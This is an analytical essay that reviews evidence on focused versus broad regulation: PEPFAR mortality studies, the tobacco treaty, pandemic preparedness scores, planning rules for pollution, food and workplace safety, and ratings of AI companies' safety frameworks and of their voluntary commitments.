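The US President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR) was the largest programme any country had devoted to a single disease. From 2003 to 2008, it worked most intensively in 12 African "focus" countries. *HIV Development Assistance and Adult Mortality in Africa* (Bendavid et al., 2012) compared nine of these with 18 other African countries, using household surveys that covered about 1.5 million adults and 60,000 deaths. It counted deaths from every cause, so its results did not depend on HIV being diagnosed correctly.

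| Annual deaths per 1,000 adults aged 15 to 59 | 2003 | 2008 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine focus countries | 8.3 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| 18 other countries | 8.5 | 6.9 | 1.6 |

The two groups started with nearly the same death rate, but the drop by 2008 was larger in the focus countries by 2.6 deaths per 1,000. After adjusting for differences between people and places, Bendavid and colleagues found that the odds of dying over the whole period from 2004 to 2008 were 16 percent lower in the focus countries, with a confidence interval from 1 to 28 percent.

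This difference-in-differences estimate would be too high if the HIV epidemic had peaked earlier in the focus countries, because deaths there would have fallen faster even without American help. A comparison within countries partly addresses this problem. In districts where PEPFAR worked more intensively, the odds of death were 17 percent lower in Tanzania and 25 percent lower in Rwanda than in other districts of the same country. But PEPFAR did not choose these districts at random, so they may also have differed in other ways.

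Other researchers have questioned the results. *The President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief and adult mortality* (Hein, Bagenda and Luo, 2020) cites a study by Duber and colleagues that found no significant difference in adult mortality. Another critic, Shelton, suspected that the estimate of lives saved was too high for Ethiopia and Nigeria, the two most populous focus countries. Miller, Bendavid and Holmes (2012) replied in *PEPFAR and Adult Mortality* that this could affect only the number of deaths averted, not the estimated reduction in risk. Charles Holmes was PEPFAR's chief medical officer and had supplied data for the original study, according to Stanford Medicine's *740000 lives saved* (2012). More recently, *The economic impact of deaths averted in PEPFAR countries* (Crown, Stenoien and colleagues, 2026) treats it as established that the programme saved lives and estimates the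 effect on national income.

#### Effects on other services

The figures for all deaths also provide a rough test of whether PEPFAR took resources from other health services. If it had, deaths from other causes should have risen and offset some of the lives saved from HIV. aidsmap's *PEPFAR funding linked to lower death rate from all causes in Africa* reports that the researchers estimated 740,800 averted deaths from all causes, compared with about 631,000 averted HIV deaths calculated from United Nations data. The total is higher than the HIV figure, so there is no sign that deaths from other causes rose.

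But the test is weak, because the confidence interval for all-cause deaths averted runs from 443,300 to about 1.8 million. At the lower end, PEPFAR would have averted 631,000 HIV deaths while roughly 188,000 additional adults died of other causes. The surveys also covered only adult deaths, so they could not detect harm to children, for example from missed vaccinations. Eran Bendavid himself called the evidence on unintended harm inconclusive.

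PEPFAR therefore provides fairly good evidence that a focused programme can save many lives, but not that focus is better than breadth. Bendavid and colleagues compared more PEPFAR funding with less, and nobody spent an equal sum on general clinics in similar countries. PEPFAR's budget, which Stanford Medicine puts at $6.8 billion in its peak year, may explain as much of its success as the focus on one disease.

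### Two studies of the tobacco convention

The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, adopted in 2003, binds 181 countries. It commits governments to a wide range of action against tobacco but has no way to enforce those commitments. WHO also grades each country on how fully it has adopted particular measures, and the criteria for the top grades are specific enough for an outsider to check. For example, a country earns the top grade for tobacco taxes if they make up at least 75 percent of the price of the most popular cigarettes, and the top grade for smoking bans if all public places are completely smoke-free. Researchers can therefore study the broad treaty and the specific measures separately.

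*Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues, 2019) studied the treaty. *Implementation of key demand-reduction measures of the WHO Framework Convention* (Gravely, Giovino and colleagues, 2017) studied five of its measures: taxes, smoking bans, large warnings on packets, advertising bans and help with quitting.

| | Hoffman and colleagues | Gravely and colleagues |
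|---|---|---|
| Question | Did cigarette consumption fall faster after the treaty? | Did smoking fall more in countries that adopted more measures? |
| Countries | 71, with over 95 percent of world consumption | 126 |
| Outcome | Cigarettes per adult, 1970 to 2015 | Share of people aged 15 or over who smoke, 2005 and 2015 |
| Comparison | The trend before 2003, and a forecast from it | Countries that adopted fewer measures |
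| Result | No detectable change worldwide | 0.94 percentage points less smoking per measure |

Consumption had been falling since about 1985, so Hoffman and colleagues tested whether it fell faster after 2003. They looked for a break in the yearly changes, and they compared actual consumption with a forecast based on each country's economy, politics, tobacco industry and level of development. Neither method showed that the treaty had sped up the decline. The result was the same when they used the start of negotiations in 1999, or the date the treaty became binding in each country, instead of 2003.

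The worldwide figure combines opposite results for rich and poorer countries. By 2013, adults in rich countries were smoking over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than forecast, while adults in low- and middle-income countries were smoking over 500 more than forecast. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that stricter rules in rich countries may have led tobacco companies to move their marketing to poorer ones. They also mention rising incomes, which made cigarettes easier to afford, and the strict tobacco rules for countries joining the EU. Any of these could have masked an effect of the treaty or been mistaken for one.

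The forecast was also too imprecise to detect a modest effect. In 2008, consumption would have had to differ from the forecast by 364 cigarettes per adult for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual level.

Gravely and colleagues found that the average country's smoking rate fell from 24.7 to 22.2 percent between 2005 and 2015. Each additional measure that a country brought up to WHO's top grade was associated with an extra fall of 1.57 percentage points, or 0.94 after adjustment for region, income and membership of the treaty. The adjustment removed about two-fifths of the association, and differences between countries that the researchers could not measure may account for some of the rest. For instance, governments may find it easier to ban smoking in bars in countries where smoking is already becoming unpopular. Three of the seven authors also worked for WHO, which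 promotes the treaty.

#### Why both can be right

A treaty can reduce smoking only if it leads governments to adopt effective measures. Gravely and colleagues tested whether such measures reduce smoking once a country adopts them, while Hoffman and colleagues tested whether the treaty itself reduced smoking, which also depends on whether it led countries to act.

Most countries did little. By 2014, 40 percent of those in Gravely and colleagues' study had no measure at the top grade, and only one had all five. The number of top grades across the 126 countries rose from 31 to 131, an increase of about 0.8 per country. If each additional top grade reduced smoking by 0.94 percentage points, the increase lowered smoking by about 0.75 points in the average country, or roughly 3 percent of smokers. Governments would have taken some of these measures without a treaty, so the treaty's own effect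 would be smaller still and could easily go undetected in a worldwide comparison.

The two studies would also be consistent if tobacco companies responded to strict measures by moving their marketing abroad. The measures would then reduce smoking in the countries that adopted them but increase it elsewhere, and the world total might hardly change. Gravely and colleagues' comparison would also overstate the measures' benefits, because the countries without them would receive the extra marketing.

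Later studies are more favourable to the treaty. Hiilamo and Glantz (2021), in *Global Implementation of Tobacco Demand Reduction Measures Specified in Framework Convention*, found that countries that had been members longer were more likely to have smoking bans and picture warnings. Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues (2024), in *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention*, attribute a fall in smoking to the treaty itself. They studied 170 countries, excluding China, and looked at people under 25, who are most likely to start smoking, and at quitting between the ages of 45 and 59. An effect in these groups might not show up in total cigarette sales.

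The evidence for the specific measures is stronger than the evidence for the treaty, but a broad approach may still be worthwhile. *The effects of tobacco control policies on global smoking prevalence* (Flor, Reitsma and colleagues, 2021) found that the measures worked better when countries adopted them together. It estimated that the world would have had about 100 million fewer smokers if, in 2009, 155 countries had adopted the strictest bans and warnings and raised prices. A broad commitment may therefore be useful mainly when it leads governments to adopt several focused requirements.

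### What makes treaties work

The tobacco result fits a wider pattern. For *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) spent ten years collecting studies of treaties of every kind. Democracy Without Borders reports that the team screened 24,096 records and found 224 evaluations with usable numbers. They then combined the results of the 82 better studies.

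Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what governments intended, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security mostly did not. Enforcement was the only design feature the team examined that seemed able to improve the less effective kinds of treaty. The plan for the review, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, gives legal penalties, fines and "naming and shaming" as examples of enforcement.

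This does not prove that adding penalties to a weak treaty would make it work. Governments decide which treaties have penalties, and they probably accept penalties most readily where they already intend to comply. Trade agreements have a further advantage, since a country that breaks one can lose access to a market it wants. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman rightly tell policymakers only that enforcement "could" make treaties more effective.

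The review also found that successful treaties work mainly by changing what governments regard as normal, rather than through slow legal processes. So a treaty can have some influence without courts or fines, although the overall record suggests this influence is usually small. Part of the weakness of broad treaties may come from their lack of penalties rather than their breadth, and a national legislature can add penalties much more easily than a conference of governments.

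### Preparedness scores and COVID-19

COVID-19 tested broad preparation. The Global Health Security Index, first published in October 2019, rates 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. Its 37 indicators, grouped into six categories, cover subjects such as laboratories, emergency plans, hospitals and the quality of government. If broad preparation works and the index measures it well, countries with high scores should have had fewer deaths.

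Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, countries that scored higher on preparedness seemed to have more deaths. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, which followed deaths until July 2020, found a correlation of 0.31 between a country's score and its reported deaths per million people. The United States had the highest score and one of the worst records among rich countries.

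#### How the adjustments change the answer

Reported deaths are a poor guide because well-prepared countries tend to count deaths better and have older populations. For example, one hypothetical country might have a high preparedness score and many old people, and record every COVID-19 death, while another has a low score and a young population, and records only one death in five.

| Per million people | High-scoring country | Low-scoring country |
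|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 2,000 | 400 |
| Actual deaths | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Deaths expected from the age of the population | 2,000 | 500 |
| Actual deaths divided by expected deaths | 1 | 4 |

The high-scoring country looks five times worse than the low-scoring one on reported deaths. The two are equal when unreported deaths are included, and the low-scoring country has done four times worse after adjusting for age.

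Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, applied this method to 183 countries. They replaced reported deaths with excess deaths, which are the deaths from all causes above the number that researchers would expect in normal times. They then divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at the American rate:

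ratio = *D* / Σ(*uᵢ* × *pᵢ*)

Here *D* is the country's excess deaths, *uᵢ* is the US death rate from COVID-19 in age group *i*, and *pᵢ* is the number of people in the country in that group. A ratio of 2 means the country had twice as many deaths as expected from its age structure.

Before the age adjustment, the correlation between the index and excess deaths was 0.11, too weak to distinguish from zero. After it, the correlation was −0.39, meaning that better-prepared countries tended to have fewer excess deaths. Rich countries tend to score well and could also buy vaccines sooner, so Ledesma and colleagues held income constant. Each additional five points on the index was still associated with a ratio 0.21 lower.

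*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, a related study, separates the corrections more clearly. It measured death rates 300 days after each country's first reported case and held income constant throughout.

| Measure of deaths | Change in death rate for each 10 percent on the index | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 3 percent higher | 7 percent lower to 14 percent higher |
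| Corrected for missing deaths | 7 percent lower | 17 percent lower to 4 percent higher |
| Corrected for missing deaths and age | 10 percent lower | 19 percent lower to no change |

Each correction moves the estimate in favour of preparedness, but even the last is only just distinguishable from no effect.

The result also depends on whose death estimates researchers use. Many countries in Africa and Asia do not record all deaths, so statisticians have to model them. Ledesma and colleagues took their main figures from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. When they used estimates from WHO or *The Economist* instead, the association disappeared. For countries with low scores, the institute's estimates were generally two to three times as high as WHO's.

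Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the other two sources rely too heavily on official death counts, and cite studies in Africa that found about ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as governments reported. They may be right, but the case for preparedness then rests on modelled deaths in the countries with the worst data. Several of the paper's authors also worked for the organisations that produce the index.

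#### Why another large study found nothing

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, examined 177 countries and found no meaningful association between preparedness scores and outcomes. They corrected for age and missing deaths, using estimates from the same research centre.

Bollyky and colleagues separately measured how many people caught the virus and what share of those infected died, while Ledesma and colleagues measured total excess deaths. If good preparation reduced infections by 10 percent and the fatality rate by 10 percent, deaths would fall by 19 percent, and a study might detect the combined effect while missing both parts. Excess deaths also include people who died of other causes because hospitals were overwhelmed, and a well-prepared country might prevent some of those deaths. Bollyky and colleagues also adjusted for more differences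 between countries, such as altitude, air pollution and body weight. Nobody has shown which of these choices accounts for the disagreement.

Bollyky and colleagues found that trust predicted infections better than preparedness did. If the association were causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust between people would have prevented about 40 percent of infections. But this is the same kind of comparison between countries, and low trust often goes with inequality and corruption, so other factors like these may explain the association.

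#### Plans and the ability to use them

The two studies agree more closely on what the index misses. Ledesma and colleagues found that the "risk environment" category, which includes effective government, infrastructure and social inequality, was the strongest predictor of fewer deaths. It was also the only category that still predicted fewer deaths when they used estimates from WHO and *The Economist*. Once they allowed for income, they found no clear association between deaths and the indicators for having or rehearsing a national emergency plan, although few countries may have rehearsed enough to show a benefit.

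The index draws on public information, so it can record that a government has published a plan but not whether officials will follow it in a crisis. Its makers say they designed it as an inventory of resources and plans, not to predict how a country would perform. That defence is reasonable, but it limits what anyone can infer from a high score. Among the 57 rich countries in the study, the United States ranked 41st on age-adjusted deaths. Ledesma and colleagues blame differing rules between states, early restrictions that delayed testing, and confused public messages. New Zealand had one of the four lowest ratios, which they attribute to strong leadership, clear communication and quick approval of the tools it needed.

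## Studies of rules for pollution, food and workplace safety

Several American laws have required companies to study their own hazards, write a plan and carry it out, which is roughly what SB 53 requires of large frontier developers. Researchers have measured what happened to toxic releases, food poisoning and workplace injuries under these laws. Inspectors in these industries can also visit a firm and compare its plan with what its staff do, which the makers of the pandemic index could not do.

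### Pollution plans in 14 states

In the 1990s, 14 states adopted laws requiring manufacturers to review their production processes and to set goals and procedures for reducing the risk from toxic chemicals. The states did not prescribe the methods or the size of the reduction, so these laws come very close to pure management-based regulation. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) followed about 31,000 factories across the country. Those subject to the laws reduced the total weight of their toxic releases by more than other factories did. They were also more likely to cut pollution at its source, for example by changing a production step so that it used less solvent. This second result suggests that the reviews changed how factories worked.

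Bennear compared changes over time in the two groups. The main weakness of this comparison is that the 14 states chose to pass planning laws. A state whose voters worry about pollution may pass such a law and also fine polluters more heavily, so its factories might have cut their releases faster even without plans.

The data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which factories report their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another study of pollution-prevention plans, points out that closer monitoring could raise or lower the reported figures, depending on whether regulators can verify them. A factory that reviews its processes might find a leak it had never counted, and its reported releases would rise even though its pollution had not. If nobody can check its figures, it might report an estimate that is too low. Total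 weight is also a crude measure of danger. A factory that replaced 1,000 pounds of a mild irritant with 100 pounds of a carcinogen would appear to have cut its pollution by 90 percent.

The gains from planning may also shrink with time, since a factory's first review will usually find the cheapest savings.

### Food plans with a measured standard

Food regulators use a planning method called HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points). A producer lists the ways its food could become contaminated, identifies the steps where it can prevent this, and sets a limit for each step, such as a minimum temperature. It then monitors those steps and keeps records. According to Food Safety Magazine's *Juice HACCP Approaches a Milestone*, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required such plans for seafood in 1995, and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) followed with meat and poultry in 1996.

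#### Juice

The FDA moved to regulate juice after a large outbreak of food poisoning in October 1996, which investigators attributed to apple juice. According to Food Safety Magazine's *Recent FDA Juice HACCP Regulations*, the agency's scientific advisers recommended safety plans together with a "5-log reduction" standard, which requires treatment to reduce the number of dangerous microbes 100,000-fold. The FDA's final rule included both. Larger producers had to comply by January 2002 and the smallest by January 2004.

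*The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP* (Minor and Parrett, 2017) estimated that the juice rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year. It applied difference-in-differences to national records of food poisoning from 1998 to 2008. The data end four years after the last producers had to comply, so the study cannot show whether the benefit lasted much longer.

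The biggest difficulty is that outbreaks are rare and uneven. If one bad batch of juice had sickened 400 people in 2000, it would have added 100 illnesses a year to the average for the four years before the rule took effect, about a fifth of the estimated benefit. The data start after the 1996 outbreak, so that outbreak does not inflate the result.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from planning. Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety*, written by a critic of the rule, argues that pasteurisation, not HACCP, solved the problem. It also objects that the FDA covered every kind of juice when only apple and orange juice were causing trouble. The point about pasteurisation is a good one, because heating juice is an obvious way to kill 99.999 percent of the microbes, and a producer could do it without a full hazard analysis. But a plan may help, since its records show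 whether every batch reached the right temperature.

Coglianese and Crum cite the juice study and Bennear's as evidence that management-based regulation can reduce risk, though they add that good results are "never guaranteed". The juice study is weaker evidence than Bennear's because the juice rule also required a measurable result.

According to the Mercatus Center, the FDA estimated the recurring cost at $23 million a year, which comes to between $45,000 and $50,000 for each illness prevented. Minor and Parrett nevertheless concluded that the benefits compared favourably with the costs.

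#### Meat and poultry

USDA's 1996 rule combined plans with a test of the finished product. Every slaughterhouse and processing plant had to write and follow a HACCP plan, while government inspectors took samples of the main raw products and tested them for *Salmonella*. USDA based its limits on the national average rate of positive samples before the rule. For broiler chickens the average was 20 percent, and a plant passed if no more than 12 of 51 samples, or about 24 percent, tested positive. The limit was set slightly above the average to leave some room for bad luck.

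USDA used the test to check the plan. A plant that failed twice had to reassess its plan, and USDA treated a third failure as proof that the plan was inadequate. Inspectors therefore did not have to judge whether the plan was sensible just by reading it.

Because the plan and the test took effect at each plant on the same date, it is hard to tell whether one of them or the combination caused any later drop in contamination. According to the Mercatus Center, USDA said it could not predict how effective the requirements would be.

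In *Supreme Beef Processors v. USDA* (2001), a federal appeals court held that USDA could not shut down a plant merely for failing the *Salmonella* tests, since the bacteria might already have been in the meat when the plant bought it. Plants still had to have plans, and USDA went on testing. Comparing contamination before and after the ruling might show what the threat of closure had added, but not what the plans achieved alone, because plants had by then spent years adjusting them to pass the tests. To measure that, USDA would have needed to require only a plan at some plants, only a standard at others, and both at the rest.

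### California's injury prevention rule

Since July 1991, California has required every employer to have an effective injury prevention programme. Employers must put the programme in writing, look for and correct hazards, train workers, and investigate injuries. Most other American workplace rules each deal with a single hazard, such as falls.

*An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program* (Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues, 2012), a study for RAND, examined whether injuries fell after inspectors cited an employer for breaking this rule. It compared cited workplaces with other inspected ones in manufacturing, transport, utilities, wholesale trade and health care, using inspections up to 2006. *Workplace safety program can reduce injuries if aggressively enforced, study finds* (Medical Xpress, 2012) gives the main results.

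| What the inspector cited | Share of inspections | Injuries afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Only the lack of a written programme | About 20% | No detectable improvement |
| Failure to train workers, deal with hazards or investigate injuries | About 5% | Fell by more than 20% over two years |

For a workplace with 100 employees, the reduction in the second row amounts to about one injury a year.

Agency leaders told the researchers that inspectors usually asked for the written programme and looked no further if the employer had one. An employer whose programme went unread could therefore pass inspection, and the study would have counted that employer as compliant. But Cal/OSHA's policy, set out in *Enforcement of 8 CCR Section 3203* (1992), was for inspectors to interview a sample of employees when judging whether a programme was effective. Auditors under Illinois's AI law will have a similar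 choice between reading records and finding out what staff do.

#### How secure the result is

The findings suggest that a plan protects workers only if someone checks whether the employer follows it, though inspectors did not assign citations at random. They often found the more specific failures while investigating an accident, and employers tend to take more care after an accident even without a citation. Unusually high injury rates also tend to fall through regression to the mean. The researchers reduced these problems, but did not eliminate them, by leaving out injuries in the year of the inspection and analysing accident investigations separately.

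In a draft of the report, Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues (2011) give details that make the finding look less secure. They had data on only 475 workplaces for inspections that did not follow an accident. The p-value for the fall in injuries was 0.07, meaning that a result at least this large would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time if the citations had no effect. A second set of injury records showed no effect, although officials thought about a quarter of the required reports were missing.

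Oddly, the draft also reports that employers without a written programme had better injury records before the inspection than employers that complied fully with the rule. This probably doesn't mean that written programmes are harmful, because more than half of the citations for a missing document went to workplaces with fewer than 20 employees, and small employers tend to report injuries less completely. Employers without a document also had about twice as many violations of other safety rules. The researchers acknowledge that underreporting may not be the whole explanation, but it is a good reason not to judge a small firm's safety by the injuries it reports.

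California's rule placed a broad duty on every employer, but deaths at work, the most reliable measure of harm, did not fall relative to other states after it took effect. The result might have been different with different enforcement.

#### Why enforcement was weak

In California, the typical fine for lacking a written safety programme was only $140, and an employer's annual chance of inspection fell by almost half after 1991, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *RAND Finds I2P2 Works in California, When It's Enforced* (2012). Employers usually complied once an inspector had cited them. But first-time inspections found violations as often in 2007 as in 1993, so the rule had not led many employers to act before an inspector arrived.

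More thorough inspections take longer, and a former head of Cal/OSHA called doing them "a resource question" (Insurance Journal, 2012). Resources have remained a problem. The California State Auditor reported that 32 percent of the agency's posts were vacant in the 2023–24 financial year.

Mendeloff and colleagues suggest a way to combine the broad rule with the specific ones. An inspector who finds an unguarded machine should order the employer to fix it and also ask why the prevention programme missed it. The unguarded machine then becomes evidence about the quality of the whole programme, much as a failed *Salmonella* test is evidence about a meat plant's plan. Britain's safety regulator does something similar with the risk assessments that employers there must write.

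### Firms that volunteer for a safety standard

OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for managing workplace safety and later formed the basis of ISO 45001. It required certain processes and procedures but no particular injury rate. Firms adopted it voluntarily, and an outside body certified them. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data from American workplaces.

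Certified workplaces were safer, partly because workplaces with fewer injuries were more likely to seek certification. To account for this selection, Viswanathan and colleagues first used propensity score matching, which pairs each certified workplace with an uncertified one that was about equally likely to seek certification, based on known characteristics. They then applied difference-in-differences to the two groups and estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20 percent.

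Matching can only account for differences that researchers can observe. Suppose a factory hires a manager who cares about safety, and in her first year she applies for certification and replaces the most dangerous machines. Researchers would attribute the whole improvement to the standard, even if she would have replaced the machines without it.

Relabelling of injuries is unlikely to explain the OHSAS result. An employer can make a serious injury look milder by giving the worker light duties instead of time off, so that the injury no longer counts as lost working time. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (2026) warns about this in a study of another scheme. If many firms had done this, cases in which workers moved to other jobs or restricted duties should have increased, but those cases also fell, by 24 percent.

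The 2026 study also shows why joining a scheme is a poor measure of safety. Enrolment had only a weak and inconsistent association with injuries, while firms that completed their action plans had up to 14 percent fewer injuries requiring time off work, excluding COVID-19 cases. Similarly, Liu, Burns and colleagues (2008), in *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program*, thought joint safety committees probably did prevent injuries where firms followed the scheme's requirements, but that too few firms did so to produce an overall effect. In both cases, the firms that completed the work may have been better managed to begin with, so the benefit of following a plan could be smaller than it appears.

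### Random inspections

The best evidence in this group concerns inspections. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compares 409 workplaces that California's regulators chose at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower costs for compensating injured workers. The researchers found no harm to employment, wages, sales or firm survival.

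Picking workplaces at random largely removes the self-selection and regression to the mean that affect the other workplace studies. The comparison may understate the value of an inspection system, because uninspected firms may also have taken more care in case they were inspected next. The comparison also cannot show which part of an inspection helped, because inspectors in California had to check for hazards such as unguarded machines as well as for a prevention programme, and could also impose fines.

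Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health*, combined results from many studies and estimated that inspected workplaces had a 25 percent lower risk of injury. The confidence interval of 3 to 43 percent includes Levine and colleagues' figure of 9 percent. The lower figure is probably the better guide, because most of the other studies were observational and inspectors often visit workplaces with bad records, where injuries would tend to fall anyway.

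The review also cites earlier work by Mischke and colleagues, who found evidence that inspections focused on specific hazards protected workers better than general ones. This is some of the most direct evidence for focus, but it concerns what inspectors examine during a visit, not how broad the law is. A regulator could enforce a broad duty through a series of narrow inspections, checking training one year and machine guards the next.

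#### Whether the effects last

Researchers disagree about how quickly the benefits of inspections fade. In their draft, Mendeloff and colleagues say that studies typically find effects only in the first year or two after an inspection that led to a penalty, because employers gradually lose the motivation to comply. Yet Mischke and colleagues found that inspections reduced injuries in the long term but not in the short term. Another review, by Dyreborg and colleagues, found that enforcement lowered the odds of an accident by about 5 percent in studies that followed workplaces for three years or more.

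These findings may partly reflect different kinds of improvement. A machine guard keeps protecting workers long after an inspection, but a manager may stop holding weekly safety meetings before the next visit. Mendeloff and colleagues hope that inspections which strengthen a firm's whole safety programme will have longer-lasting effects, but they call this "plausible, but hardly guaranteed". The reviews Schubert and colleagues cite suggest that first inspections improve compliance the most, so a regulator with few staff might do better to inspect every firm once before returning to any.

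### How plans, standards and inspections work together

The studies cover several combinations of the three tools.

| Rule or scheme | Tools | Comparison | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| State pollution laws | Plan | Factories not subject to the laws | Larger falls in toxic releases |
| Juice rule | Plan and measured standard | Difference-in-differences | 462 to 508 fewer illnesses a year |
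| Meat and poultry rule | Plan, measured standard and government testing | None that separates the parts | Unknown for each part |
| California's prevention rule | Plan and inspection | Other inspected workplaces | Over 20% fewer injuries after citations for poor practice |
| OHSAS 18001 | Plan and outside certification | Matched uncertified workplaces | 20% fewer injuries and illnesses |
| Random inspections in California | Inspection against all safety rules | Eligible workplaces not picked | 9% fewer injuries |

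Bennear's study is the main evidence that requiring firms to plan can work even when the rule does not prescribe a result. California's experience is less encouraging, possibly because a factory that reviews its use of chemicals can save money on materials and waste, while a small employer may see a safety programme as paperwork. Planning rules may therefore work best where firms already have a reason to act on what they find.

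The two California studies also allow a rough estimate of how much the planning rule added to the injury reduction from inspections. About 5 percent of inspections cited poor practice under the rule, and injuries at those workplaces then fell by roughly 20 percent more than at other inspected workplaces. Averaged over all inspections, that is a reduction of about 1 percent, compared with the 9 percent that Levine and colleagues found for random inspections. This comparison is loose because the samples differ, but it suggests that most of the benefit came from other parts of the inspection, such as orders to remove particular hazards. The planning rule might have contributed more if inspectors had looked beyond the written plan more often.

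A measured standard can show that a plan is failing even when an inspector cannot tell why, so it is especially useful where good practice is hard to observe. But it covers only the hazard it measures. A chicken plant could pass every *Salmonella* test and still sell meat contaminated with listeria or metal fragments, and its customers depend on the plan to protect them from those hazards.

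## Ratings of AI developers' frameworks and records of compliance

Researchers have compared workplace safety plans with injuries, but nobody has been able to compare AI developers' frameworks with the harm they are meant to prevent. The available studies assess how much the companies have promised and whether they have kept their promises, and the companies control most of the evidence.

### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

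*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the research organisation SaferAI, rated the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria. The criteria come from the risk management framework of Campos and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the ratings. A company's score therefore partly reflects how closely it agrees with SaferAI about good risk management.

For each criterion, SaferAI checked each framework against a list of practices and gave it a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent. A score of 0 means the framework does not mention the subject, 50 means it gives decent information but leaves important gaps, and 100 means it could hardly be better. The criteria are grouped into four dimensions, and the more important ones carry more weight within their dimension. The overall score is the simple average of the four dimension scores. Anthropic's scores of 26, 21,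 41 and 49, for example, average 34.

| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
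| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best mark on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row describes an imaginary company that copied the best promise any of the twelve had made on each subject. It would score 54 percent, three times the median, so most companies could promise much more by adopting what others have already promised. That score is probably somewhat too high, because taking the best of twelve marks on each criterion favors marks that were too generous. Also, 16 of the 65 best marks went to companies outside the leading five, which may find ambitious promises easier to make if their models are less dangerous. One of these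 companies, G42, wrote its framework with SaferAI's help.

The gaps between the median and the best marks suggest two different problems. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, although banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, and some AI companies have copied them. The others could adopt these existing practices. In risk analysis, even the best marks are low. Every company scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept in terms that outsiders could verify, and the median for measures against loss of control was 6 percent. Companies may not yet know how to do these things well.

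Promises about containing models, including the security of their weights, were more precise. The best marks for containment combine to 74 percent, compared with 40 percent for safeguards against misuse. SaferAI suggests that security teams can borrow from established cybersecurity practice. This supports the idea that weight security is one of the subjects best suited to early focused requirements.

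#### Why the scores do not measure safety

SaferAI scored only the text of each framework, so a commitment worded "we will" earned more than one worded "we may", whatever the company later did. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, where developers usually publish them. A cautious company that wrote little down would score badly. A company could also earn credit for having a capability threshold even if the threshold was too high to catch a dangerous model.

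The rankings also depend on what the raters count. SaferAI put Meta one point above Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, a project that looks at companies' wider conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. Like the pandemic preparedness index, SaferAI's scores measure plans, so they are useful for finding missing promises but not for determining which company is safest.

### Which White House promises companies kept

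Sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, on subjects from testing models to labelling AI-generated images. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned these into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, as of the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored every company, agreed on 76 percent of the 480 decisions, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

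The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80 and Google at 77. Apple, which had signed up last, in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13.

| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Half the companies made no such models; the other half averaged 84% |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | All 16 described capabilities; five published safety evaluations |
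| Study and reduce risks to society | 55% | Two showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Share information on risks | 53% | All joined a forum; two showed that they shared information with the government |
| Have testers attack the models | 35% | Two covered every type of risk listed |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | None showed that it helped citizens understand AI |
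| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

The two figures for model weights differ because Palantir has no marks in one part of the paper and full marks in another. This commitment ranked last with either figure.

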